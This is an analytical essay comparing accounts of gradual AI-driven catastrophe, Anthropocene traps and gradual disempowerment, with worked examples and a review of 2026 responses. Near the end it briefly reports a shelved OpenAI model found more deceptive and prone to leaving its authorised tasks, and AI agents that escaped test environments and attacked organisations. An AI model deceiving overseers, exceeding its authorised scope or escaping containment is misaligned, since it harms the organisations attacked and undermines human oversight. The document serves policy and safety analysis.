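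Accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment mainly in how the process ends. Kasirzadeh describes institutions that become too fragile to withstand a shock. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could become more efficient and stable than ever and still stop serving people. For example, a power grid might fail after repeated cyberattacks under accumulative risk, whereas under gradual disempowerment it might reliably supply data centres while households can no longer afford electricity.

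In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, focuses on how harms affect one another. He divides the model into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the overall harm much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the overall harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

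The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of weapons, accidents and unemployment. Bales notes that accidents could become worse even if AI made fewer mistakes than people, because one failure could bring down a whole connected system. To see how harms might interact, suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cause 100 deaths alone and a disease outbreak would cause 1,000. If the attack came during the outbreak, when the hospitals were full, the two might cause 3,000 deaths instead of 1,100. False rumours about treatment could raise the number further.

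Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that many people and institutions still share power, that change is slow enough for people to respond with the help of AI, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. The paper on mutualism, by contrast, relies on an insatiable AI. Bales also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as the chance that it will help cyber defenders more than attackers. Bales aims to show that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, much as engineers study how a space mission might fail without predicting that it will.

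Bales's account is broader than gradual disempowerment, which Bales treats as one of the dangers that deserve attention alongside AI takeover. The account includes deliberate misuse and sudden disasters, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require. Bales also regards Kasirzadeh's account as complementary, with a different framing and different evidence.

The accounts lead to different priorities. A government that improved its defences against cyberattacks, disinformation and epidemics would reduce the risk of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes and several of the harms that Bales lists. If it did so by replacing most of its officials, soldiers and police with AI, it could also make gradual disempowerment more likely.

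## Where the two accounts agree and where they differ

A government that automates its defences may make its citizens safer but less powerful. Someone using the Anthropocene traps framework would look mainly at their safety, while someone worried about gradual disempowerment would look mainly at their power. The table compares the two accounts point by point.

| Question | Anthropocene traps | Gradual disempowerment |
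|---|---|---|
| What do people lose? | Well-being | Influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Why did things go well before? | The practice was useful when it began | Institutions needed people's work, taxes and cooperation |
| What part does AI play? | One of 14 traps, and a factor in several others | The main cause |
| How capable must AI become? | Capable enough for people to rely on it | Better or cheaper than people at almost everything institutions need |
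| What prevents a return? | People can't uninvent the technology | People have nothing left to bargain with |
| Where does nature come in? | Well-being depends on it | Mostly as land, energy and materials for which people and AI compete |
| What would help? | The ability to notice traps and change course | Limits on AI's influence and more influence for people |

### Shared ground

In both accounts, many decisions made for good reasons can together cause serious harm, such as when farmers buy stronger pesticides or banks let software handle their smaller loans. Neither account depends on a hostile machine, since an AI that does exactly what its operator asks can still contribute to the harm.

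Competition makes these decisions hard to avoid. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues write of "selfish states" and "selfish corporations" that pursue short-term interests. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who argue in a study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues add that humanity as a whole has no rival, so no competition improves its global rules. These points are compatible because competition can be too strong between companies and still be absent at the global level, the one level where it might have helped.

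Both groups also cite *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), in which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson treat ideas and habits as variants that compete and spread. In the traps framework, people spread these variants, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI has started to spread them too. Their example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted Sydney's replies, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it may have spread partly because it is easy for models to reproduce.

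Finally, both groups expect problems in one system to make others worse. The traps researchers judged the links between 182 pairs of traps. Kulveit and colleagues consider only the economy, culture and the state, and they give examples for each of the six directions of influence among them. For instance, a culture that comes to despise an industry can leave it unable to hire skilled staff. Kulveit and colleagues don't score these links, so nobody can check them against the traps group's matrix.

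This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both groups reason from similar theories of cultural evolution and neither has measured how strongly competition pushes organisations to replace people.

### Well-being or influence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people are disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The Anthropocene traps framework defines harm in terms of well-being, so influence matters only through its effect on well-being.

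There are good reasons for each choice. Patients under anaesthetic give up all control for a few hours and are better off for it, so losing control isn't always bad. But influence lets people correct mistakes that nobody foresaw, including mistakes about what is good for them. A fall in influence may therefore give earlier warning, while a fall in well-being is better evidence of how bad things have become.

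Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the difference with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art and spread cultural knowledge more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish while losing its influence to AI. The comparison fits only the outcome, because Indigenous peoples lost most of their influence through conquest and disease rather than through a series of sensible decisions of their own.

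The accounts also differ over why institutions ever served people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumers account for around 70% of spending, so the economy has consisted largely of people making things for other people. States needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, invested in education and became democracies about two generations later.

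The traps group instead explains how large, cooperative societies came to exist, chiefly through selection among groups, but not why such a society would treat its members well. An army can be highly cooperative and still starve its soldiers, as long as it wins. Dependence partly explains good treatment, because a state that needs healthy recruits has a reason to feed them. The two explanations are fairly compatible, but they lead to different expectations about AI. If people prospered because their practices were useful, they should check whether they still are, whereas if institutions needed them, they should worry about becoming unnecessary even while everything works.

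### One trap or the main cause

If all AI disappeared, climate change, overconsumption and most of the other traps would continue. Gradual disempowerment would largely stop, although some of the behaviour behind it is older than AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

Members of the traps group have since given AI a larger role. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* (2025), by Delannoy, Sampieri and colleagues, examines AI through all 14 traps instead of leaving it in one row of the table. It finds that AI could help with gathering information, efficiency and ecological research, but also strengthens the pursuit of growth for its own sake, infrastructure lock-in and arms races. In this account, AI speeds up several other traps more than it acts as a separate trap. This brings the group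 closer to Kulveit and colleagues, but the traps framework still differs in that AI worsens problems that would exist anyway and can also reduce them.

The two accounts differ in how capable AI must become. People can become trapped by quite ordinary software if they rely on it and it serves them badly. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, but it does require AI to eventually compete with people in almost every role. If AI had stopped improving in December 2026, people could still have become dependent on it and trapped. Disempowerment would probably have stopped partway, because institutions would still have needed people for whatever AI couldn't do.

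### What prevents a return

Suppose most people in a country want to go back to human judges. Permanence, the traps group's mechanism for AI, wouldn't stop them from banning the software from courts, though the country might have too few trained judges left. In the other account, they are held back because they can't make anyone listen.

The country should train judges if nobody remembers how to do the work, but if the problem is power, trained judges will be of little use unless someone can force the government to appoint them.

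Kulveit and colleagues also describe a process that connects the two, anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If enough students avoid translation because they expect the jobs to disappear, there may be too few translators ten years later, and companies will have to use AI even where it does the work badly, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. In the traps group's terms, the shortage is a constraint, but it also weakens people's bargaining position, and it can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone.

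### Nature as a limit or as a resource

On land, energy and raw materials, Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that AI will outbid people. If a company bought farmland for a data centre, the traps researchers would also ask what happens to the soil and the river, as they would if a farmer bought it.

Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment" and suggest learning from systems ecology. But the ecosystem they mean is a civilisation of people and machines, and they give little attention to natural ecosystems.

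Other AI safety researchers have given the environment a larger role. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI as capable as people, and die out as a result. Critch named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes of death. In his scenario, environmental damage kills people after they have lost control, whereas in the traps framework people can do the damage themselves while fully in control.

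### A welfare agency over ten years

An invented benefits agency illustrates these differences in practice. It receives 100,000 applications a year, a tenth of them from people with irregular incomes, and each caseworker can decide 200 a year. Over ten years, the agency hands most decisions to AI. Staff and claimants can suggest changes to the rules throughout.

| | Start | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
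|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that AI decides | 0% | 20% | 60% | 98% |
| Caseworkers | 500 | 400 | 200 | 25 |
| Applications they could decide without AI | 100% | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals, all applicants | 6% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Wrong refusals, applicants with irregular incomes | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Suggested rule changes that the agency adopts | 40% | 30% | 15% | 2% |

A researcher using the traps framework would start with well-being. Wrong refusals have fallen by half, from 6,000 a year to 3,000, but among people with irregular incomes they have doubled, from 800 to 1,600, which the average does not show. The researcher could raise the alarm in year 3 if the agency publishes error rates for each group, but if it publishes only the average, no one might ever do so.

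One agency is far too small to count as an Anthropocene trap. The same pattern would have to appear on several continents, which could easily happen if many governments bought similar software. The researcher would also see that by year 6 the agency couldn't go back quickly, because its staff could handle only 40% of applications.

A researcher worried about disempowerment would look first at who can still change anything. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in legal processes and policy, how complicated laws have become, and how well democratic procedures still work. The share of suggestions the agency adopts is a simple measure of this kind. It falls from 40% to 30% by year 3, which would be concerning even if every error rate were falling. This drop alone proves little, because the agency might have adopted the best ideas first, but that explanation is hard to believe by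 year 10, when the share is 2%.

Kulveit and colleagues also stress that laws reach people through officials who use their own judgement. A caseworker who meets a man living in his car may interpret a rule generously, or complain to a manager until the rule changes. Caseworkers can also strike. A month's strike would delay about 8,300 applications at the start but fewer than 200 in year 10, when the minister might not notice it.

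Both researchers would advise the agency to publish error rates by group and keep enough trained staff to manage without the AI. The traps researcher might also ask whether the agency needed AI at all, since it would have far fewer decisions to make if it could use tax records to pay everyone below a certain income. The other researcher would want people to have real authority, for example through a panel of claimants and citizens that can change the rules, and a right to have a person decide.

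They could disagree about the benefits themselves. If AI has also taken many claimants' jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay generous benefits, the traps researcher would welcome the fall in poverty. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that such a policy moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The benefits may still be worth paying, since people left in poverty would have little influence too.

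Finally, suppose the agency corrects its AI so that wrong refusals fall to 1% in every group, and keeps 500 trained caseworkers in reserve. The traps researcher would have few objections left, but the other researcher would still ask who could change the rules if people came to think them unfair.

### Comfortable but powerless

The same improvement could happen across a whole country. In this hypothetical country, after 30 years of automation, people live longer, the air is cleaner, and average life satisfaction has risen from 6.5 to 8 out of 10. Parliament still meets, but it passes whatever laws its AI systems draft. When millions of people sign a petition, nothing happens, because no official has both the authority and the knowledge to act on it.

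Kulveit and colleagues would call these people disempowered. They argue that losing the ability to direct the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below today's level. But the case doesn't fit their terminology well. They define a system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and this country's institutions do that very well. In their argument, people lose power because institutions become misaligned, but here people have lost power even though the institutions are aligned. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the institutions will probably drift because nothing now keeps them aligned. That is a reasonable prediction, but the case would be much less frightening if it were wrong.

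A traps researcher would find no harm so far. The framework's measure of subjective well-being includes whether people can fulfil their goals, and someone who wants to change a law can't. But most people have other goals, so the national average would barely fall. Asking people whether they feel free might not reveal the loss either, because they could choose their friends, hobbies and homes, and feel in charge of their lives, without having any say over the budget.

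The country could still be in a potential trap under the framework, because its second criterion includes harm that researchers have only hypothesised. Researchers would then have to explain why well-being should fall later. The most obvious explanation is the argument for gradual disempowerment, which holds that institutions eventually stop serving people they no longer need. Without that argument, the framework gives no reason to worry about this country.

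### In control and running out of fish

In the opposite case, people keep all their influence and use it badly. Voters in several coastal countries want cheap fish, and their governments use AI to find it. The AI sends boats straight to the remaining shoals, so catches can stay high even as fish become scarce, and everybody misses the warning that shrinking catches would have given.

Suppose the sea contains 500,000 tonnes of fish and would contain 1 million if nobody fished. In a standard model, the stock grows each year by 0.4 × N × (1 − N/K), where N is the present stock and K is the 1 million tonnes the sea can support. At 500,000 tonnes, the stock grows by 100,000 tonnes a year, its maximum, but the boats take 120,000.

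| After | Fish left in the sea (tonnes) | That year's catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 480,000 | 120,000 |
| 5 years | 395,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 years | 241,000 | 120,000 |
| 13 years | 64,000 | 120,000 |
| 14 years | 0 | 88,000 |

The catch stays the same for 13 years, so anyone who looks only at the fish market would think the sea was healthy. In the 14th year, the boats catch all the remaining fish.

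People haven't been disempowered, since the governments did what voters asked and the AI did what the governments asked. Later generations will have fewer choices, but they will still control whatever remains. Under the traps framework, however, the outcome is a clear failure if it happens on several continents. It belongs mainly under the overshoot and overconsumption traps, and masking explains why nobody acted in time. It fits the technological autonomy trap less well, unless one argues that the AI served people's goals but not their needs.

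Self-driving cars could produce a milder version of the same problem. In *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, María Pérez-Ortiz (2026) cites estimates that automation reduces a car's operating emissions by 21% on average through better fuel economy. But it also makes travel easier, and estimates of the extra distance households would travel range from 2% to 47%. If the saving applies to every kilometre, total emissions would fall by 19% at the low end of that range and rise by 16% at the high end, with the break-even point at about 27%. For electric cars, a study that included manufacturing and infrastructure found that self-driving models may cause about 8% more emissions than ordinary ones. In this example, emissions can rise even though nobody loses control and every car does what its passenger wants.

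### Two literatures that rarely meet

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues couldn't have cited Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper came out more than a year later, but they cite no AI safety research at all where they discuss AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite nothing on Anthropocene traps or resilience.

Pérez-Ortiz builds on the traps paper and argues that AI safety research deals mainly with whether AI systems pursue the intended aims and stay under control. Pérez-Ortiz proposes an approach called planet-centred AI, which examines what happens when people use well-behaved systems on a large scale. This is a fair criticism of much safety research, but Kulveit and colleagues, whom Pérez-Ortiz doesn't cite, had already made a very similar one from within the field.

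*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, a review by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), cites both accounts but doesn't compare them. Its aim is to connect research on worst-case outcomes with research on how dangers arise within a connected world. It mentions evolutionary traps to explain why selection among companies and countries can favour behaviour that harms everyone, and gradual disempowerment as one way AI could lead to catastrophe before it matches people's general abilities.

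### Some common terms

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a vocabulary that researchers on both sides could use. A hazard is an event or process that could directly cause a disaster. Vulnerability is whatever makes a system suffer badly from a hazard, and amplification is the process by which the damage grows. Latent risk exists now but becomes active only under certain conditions. Their example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, where the danger stays dormant until the spraying suddenly stops and the planet warms very quickly.

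In the welfare agency, a faulty update that rejects thousands of valid claims would be a hazard. The agency is vulnerable if it has no other way to decide claims. The damage is amplified if rejected claimants lose their homes and then their jobs. The missing caseworkers are a latent risk, since nobody needs them until the AI fails. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that growing complexity is often irreversible because people lose the knowledge and equipment that older methods required.

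The vocabulary works less well for a slow loss of influence. Arnscheidt and colleagues define global catastrophic risk by loss of life and well-being, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to scale. By this definition, a worldwide collapse of food supplies would count as a catastrophe, but the comfortable but powerless country would not. They avoid the term "existential risk" because it requires judging which outcomes are as bad as extinction. This sensibly keeps the review manageable, but it leaves out the question on which the two accounts disagree most.

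They also mention gradual disempowerment as an example of social and economic destabilisation, which describes it poorly because a society could become more stable as its people lost power. They acknowledge that it is hard to describe slow-moving dangers as hazards that occur with some probability.

Planet-centred AI contributes methods more than terms. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to compare an AI system with simple alternatives, including no AI at all, and to treat its use as provisional, deciding in advance which results should make them change or withdraw it. The welfare agency could agree to stop expanding its AI if wrong refusals rose by more than two percentage points in any group, or if its staff could no longer handle half of all applications. The first rule reflects a concern with well-being. The second keeps it possible to go back and preserves some of the caseworkers' bargaining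 power. Both rules would have been triggered by year 6.

Pérez-Ortiz also recommends showing conflicts between aims openly instead of combining them into a single score. Judged this way, the agency makes fewer mistakes overall in year 10 than in year 6, but people have less influence over it. Citizens could look at both figures and decide how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep more control.

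The paper's central claim is that, in complex and disputed areas, AI built for efficiency or other narrow aims is more likely to increase instability than to reduce it. Pérez-Ortiz calls this falsifiable and proposes testing whether planet-centred systems do better than ordinary ones. That experiment would be useful, but it would test a different claim, because planet-centred AI could do better even if ordinary AI also made farming, for example, more stable. To test the original claim, researchers would have to compare ordinary AI with no AI.

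### What each side could borrow

The traps framework most needs a precise definition of lost leverage. A group's leverage over an institution could be defined as what the institution would lose, before someone else could do the group's work, if the group stopped cooperating. For the caseworkers, this is roughly the number of decisions missed each month multiplied by the number of months needed to replace the caseworkers. Researchers could estimate this leverage for nurses, soldiers or taxpayers in different countries and see whether it falls as AI spreads.

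Lost leverage could then become a sixth trapping mechanism. It differs from conflict, which is already on the list, because the parties to a conflict still have something the others want. People without leverage have nothing to offer, so nobody needs to negotiate with them. Lost leverage would also explain why the technological autonomy trap might close even though people can delete software.

AI safety researchers could borrow the idea of ecological limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics but none for the natural world. A country could do well on all of them while its fish stocks collapsed. If researchers also tracked the condition of soils, rivers and fisheries, they could identify societies whose people have plenty of influence but are using it in ways that destroy the natural resources they depend on.

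They could also make more use of masking. Kulveit and colleagues mention that economic growth could mask a shift in power, but they don't examine how. The traps group's idea of shifting baselines suggests one way, since a generation that has never been able to argue with a caseworker won't miss it. Rising pay could also mislead people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins and collapse shortly before it is complete. Workers whose pay rose every year would see little reason to worry, and a government that waited for wages to fall would have very little time to act.

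## Whether societies would push back

Workers whose pay is rising may see little reason to act, but people sometimes resist a technology before it has harmed them. Such resistance is a form of negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a room warms and the thermostat turns the heating down. Both accounts rely mainly on positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same, as when one company automates and its rivals have to follow. If the negative feedback is strong enough, people might avoid both the trap and the disempowerment.

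In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of a gradual AI catastrophe leave out this feedback. Jedlička examines two closely, gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

### Technological determinism

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology matters more. Jedlička thinks both accounts remain essentially deterministic, although they discuss the economy, culture and politics at length. In both, people lose jobs and influence but seldom organise against these losses.

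Jedlička blames this partly on the choice of theory. Both accounts treat society as a set of connected systems, an approach that sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act. Both also extend present trends into the future. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", but a war or a single political decision can reverse a trend.

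As an alternative to determinism, Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička still sees some value in determinism because it draws attention to limits that no society can avoid, such as the energy that AI needs.

### How people could change the course

People respond to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. In a classic example from sociology, customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Likewise, if a company lays off staff after a bad investment, the political response depends on whether the public blames AI.

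Beliefs can also lead people to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička notes that many workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. But people whose income depends on AI could organise too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including employees of AI companies and their suppliers, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence.

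Early choices can limit later ones, which social scientists call path dependence. For example, the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width in 1846, and a railway gauge is hard to change once adopted. For AI, Jedlička expects decisions about training data and about whether to publish a model's weights to have lasting effects. Early safeguards could last just as long. A country that required human judges from the start might find that rule hard to abandon.

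Countries also differ in their institutions. The European Union has binding rules and fairly generous social security, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

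The last two mechanisms are psychological. People form attachments to AI companions and may then defend them. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. The opposite response is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems to be under threat. For example, a teenager might refuse to use an AI tutor that reports every mistake to a parent, while a younger sister grows fond of hers.

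These mechanisms make the future harder to predict, but only some of them would hold AI back. Loyalty and attachment would help it spread, while beliefs, early choices and national differences could help or hinder it. Jedlička acknowledges that the list is not a complete predictive model.

### A social singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast, perhaps by improving itself, that it transforms society. Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come first, a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect the technological one. Protests and slow regulation count only if they become powerful enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI.

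If voters in several large countries became convinced that AI would take most jobs within five years, they might elect governments that closed data centres, even though nearly all voters still had jobs. The forecast would then have helped prevent the job losses it predicted. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings, in which case the technological singularity could still follow.

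The idea is a useful reminder that the political crisis could come before the technical breakthrough. But it is difficult to test, because Jedlička doesn't specify how large a response has to be and thinks its timing is very hard to predict.

Jedlička also goes slightly too far in claiming that Kulveit and colleagues ignore people's interpretations. They describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, and this depends entirely on what students believe. A fairer criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues pay much more attention to expectations that speed up the loss of human influence than to expectations that might prevent it.

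### Whether resistance would come in time

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance works only while people have something to withhold. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites lost even though the soldiers could have refused their orders. A government with automated police wouldn't run the risk of refusal, so past revolts may be a poor guide to one late in the process. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose also assume that people can still act, so their argument is partly a warning about what happens if nobody does.

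Jedlička's best answer is that people can push back sooner. They are already objecting to AI while institutions still need them, and early resistance can achieve a good deal. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing Riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines were slow to return. But farms did eventually mechanise.

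The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. More possible turning points don't necessarily make a bad outcome less likely. If a ban has a 90% chance of renewal each year, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but a lapse is decisive only if people can't restore the ban. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can reverse their loss of influence, and for how long.

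### How far the critique applies to the traps

Much of the critique does not apply to the traps framework, which allows for intentional cultural change as part of evolvability and counts conflict among its trapping mechanisms. The group's follow-up study, *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis* (2026), includes races between capacities and traps, which are the two-way feedback Jedlička wants.

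The criticism is stronger for AI, though. The researchers found no such race involving technological autonomy. The innovation loop is also fairly deterministic, since people in it answer each problem with another invention and nobody refuses one. The framework is mostly about what "society" can recognise or change, but in practice one group usually has to force another to act.

Researchers who study Anthropocene traps could answer that people resist only the harm they notice. Resistance can be short-sighted too. A government might ban a chatbot that embarrassed a minister and keep software that wrongly refuses thousands of benefit claims. More resistance would help only if people aimed it at the right systems.

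### Unequal gains and harms

A more basic objection is that "humanity" is not a single actor that walks into a trap or loses its influence. Kelecha (2026) similarly argues in *Polycrisis and global inequality* that polycrisis research often describes a shared predicament but neglects who caused it and who suffers most. Many people in poorer countries have lived with overlapping emergencies for decades. In Kelecha's view, the polycrisis seems new mainly because rich countries can no longer shield themselves from it.

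Kelecha traces the crises to an unequal world economy rooted in colonialism and in the market-centred policies of recent decades. Countries that cut public services under pressure from international lenders, for instance, had less protection when COVID-19 arrived. Kelecha bases this interpretation on policies and published debates, and does not test statistically how much each cause contributed. But the narrower claim that crises harm people unequally doesn't depend on this interpretation.

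Averages can hide such inequality. Suppose AI raises the yearly income of one billion people by $3,000 each and lowers that of two billion people by $1,000 each. World income rises by $1 trillion, yet twice as many people lose as gain. Whether the practice has become maladaptive then depends on how much weight each person's loss receives, which the traps framework doesn't specify.

Inequality also affects who can push back. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the staff can't vote for the officials who regulate the bank. They can strike, but the bank no longer needs their work. Parents in New York who dislike a school's software can at least vote against the mayor.

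Poorer countries still have some ways to push back. Kelecha describes a plan by Barbados to reform climate finance, and notes that debt cancellation and a global wealth tax have entered mainstream debate. A coalition of poorer countries could similarly demand a share of AI revenue or access to safety records. Kelecha also warns against treating the Global South as united, since governments and social movements there often oppose each other.

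Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues could reply that unequal gains are part of how a trap works, because those who profit from a harmful practice have a reason to block change. Kulveit and colleagues could say that the same inequality makes disempowerment more likely, because the people best able to stop it would be the last to lose by it, and by then everyone else might have too little influence to help them. Neither reply justifies using the word "humanity" for the earlier stages, when some people gain power at others' expense.

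### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The clearest resistance of 2026 came from parents and teachers. In March, New York City's education department proposed guidelines that left most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. After an intense backlash, the schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In September, the city announced a one-year ban on generative AI for students up to eighth grade (usually age 13 or 14). On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year ban for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

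*NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that New York City's school AI ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. The city has dropped more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features switched off, and it prohibits companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school students may try five approved tools with a trained teacher supervising. Teachers can use AI to plan lessons and translate, but not to grade work or counsel a student in crisis.

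These rules have probably slowed dependence among younger students, at least during lessons. They change little for teachers, and in New York's high schools they redirect dependence towards approved tools. The Los Angeles ban applies only to the district's devices, so students can still use a chatbot on a phone at home. Together the two bans cover about 980,000 students, while OpenAI added more than that many weekly users per day, on average, between late February and late September.

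That comparison understates their importance, because children are still acquiring skills that adults already have. A child who learns to write an essay unaided keeps some of that ability for life. But one year is a small part of a school career, and both districts have changed course before. They blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. Mills Rodrigo expects that if they back away from restrictions again, they will meet organised opposition, which they did not face the first time.

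Students also notice some uses of AI more easily than others. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) describes an AI-generated poster of a school's hawk mascot. A 17-year-old pinned a protest note beneath it, other students signed the note, and the poster eventually came down. Another student complained about gibberish captions on AI-generated slides in health lessons. Better software would have produced a convincing hawk and readable captions, and the students might not have protested. That supports the traps researchers' point about hidden harm, although these students objected to AI on principle and not just to its mistakes.

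### Lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

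So far the lawsuits have changed little, and if they succeed they will probably shift dependence to safer products more than reduce it. The allegations concern unsafe behaviour and misleading claims, so OpenAI could respond with better age checks and clearer warnings. Parents might then trust ChatGPT more and let their children use it more often. A safer product would still be an improvement for those children.

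Suits could have a larger effect by making evidence public. When American states settled with the big tobacco companies in 1998, the companies had to pay the states and publish millions of internal documents, and cigarette prices rose. If the suits against OpenAI revealed what the company knew about harm to its users, other governments and parents could act on that evidence. The disclosure would weaken masking even if the number of users kept growing.

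### A shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

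This decision was negative feedback from inside OpenAI, to the company's own disadvantage, and it contradicts the simplest version of the argument that competition always wins. But it had little effect on how much people depend on AI. People kept using the existing models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The decision may have changed which model people rely on, and perhaps made that model safer.

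OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Slower releases give outsiders more time to study each model. But OpenAI sets these requirements itself and could relax them if a rival pulled ahead. Withholding a model for a year while competitors sold something similar would be a harder test of its commitment to them.

### European enforcement

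Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments during the summer. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.

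The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

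By early December, enforcement had therefore changed little for users, and a fine might not change much either. For a company with yearly sales of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is small next to the $30 billion that OpenAI was planning to raise in September. The power to restrict sales matters more, because a company that wanted European customers would have to change its product. But unless the Commission kept whole categories of AI off the market, restrictions would mostly shift dependence to models that met the rules.

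### Resistance that lasts

These four cases have changed which AI systems people use more than how much they use them, and none comes close to a social singularity. They do show that parents, officials and even AI companies can interrupt the spread of AI, which neither account rules out, but it is difficult to turn an interruption into a lasting limit.

If AI does 10% of a country's work and its share grows by 20% a year, it will do 80% after about 11 years. A one-year pause would delay that to about 12 years, and cutting the growth rate to 10% a year would delay it to about 22. Only a lasting limit, such as a rule that keeps AI's share below 30%, would prevent it. Temporary bans are similar to the pause, as are decisions to shelve a model when its successor comes out a few weeks later. Strikes by workers about to be replaced are also similar, unless the workers win permanent rules while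 their employer still needs them. A delay can still be useful if people use the time to train staff or write better laws.

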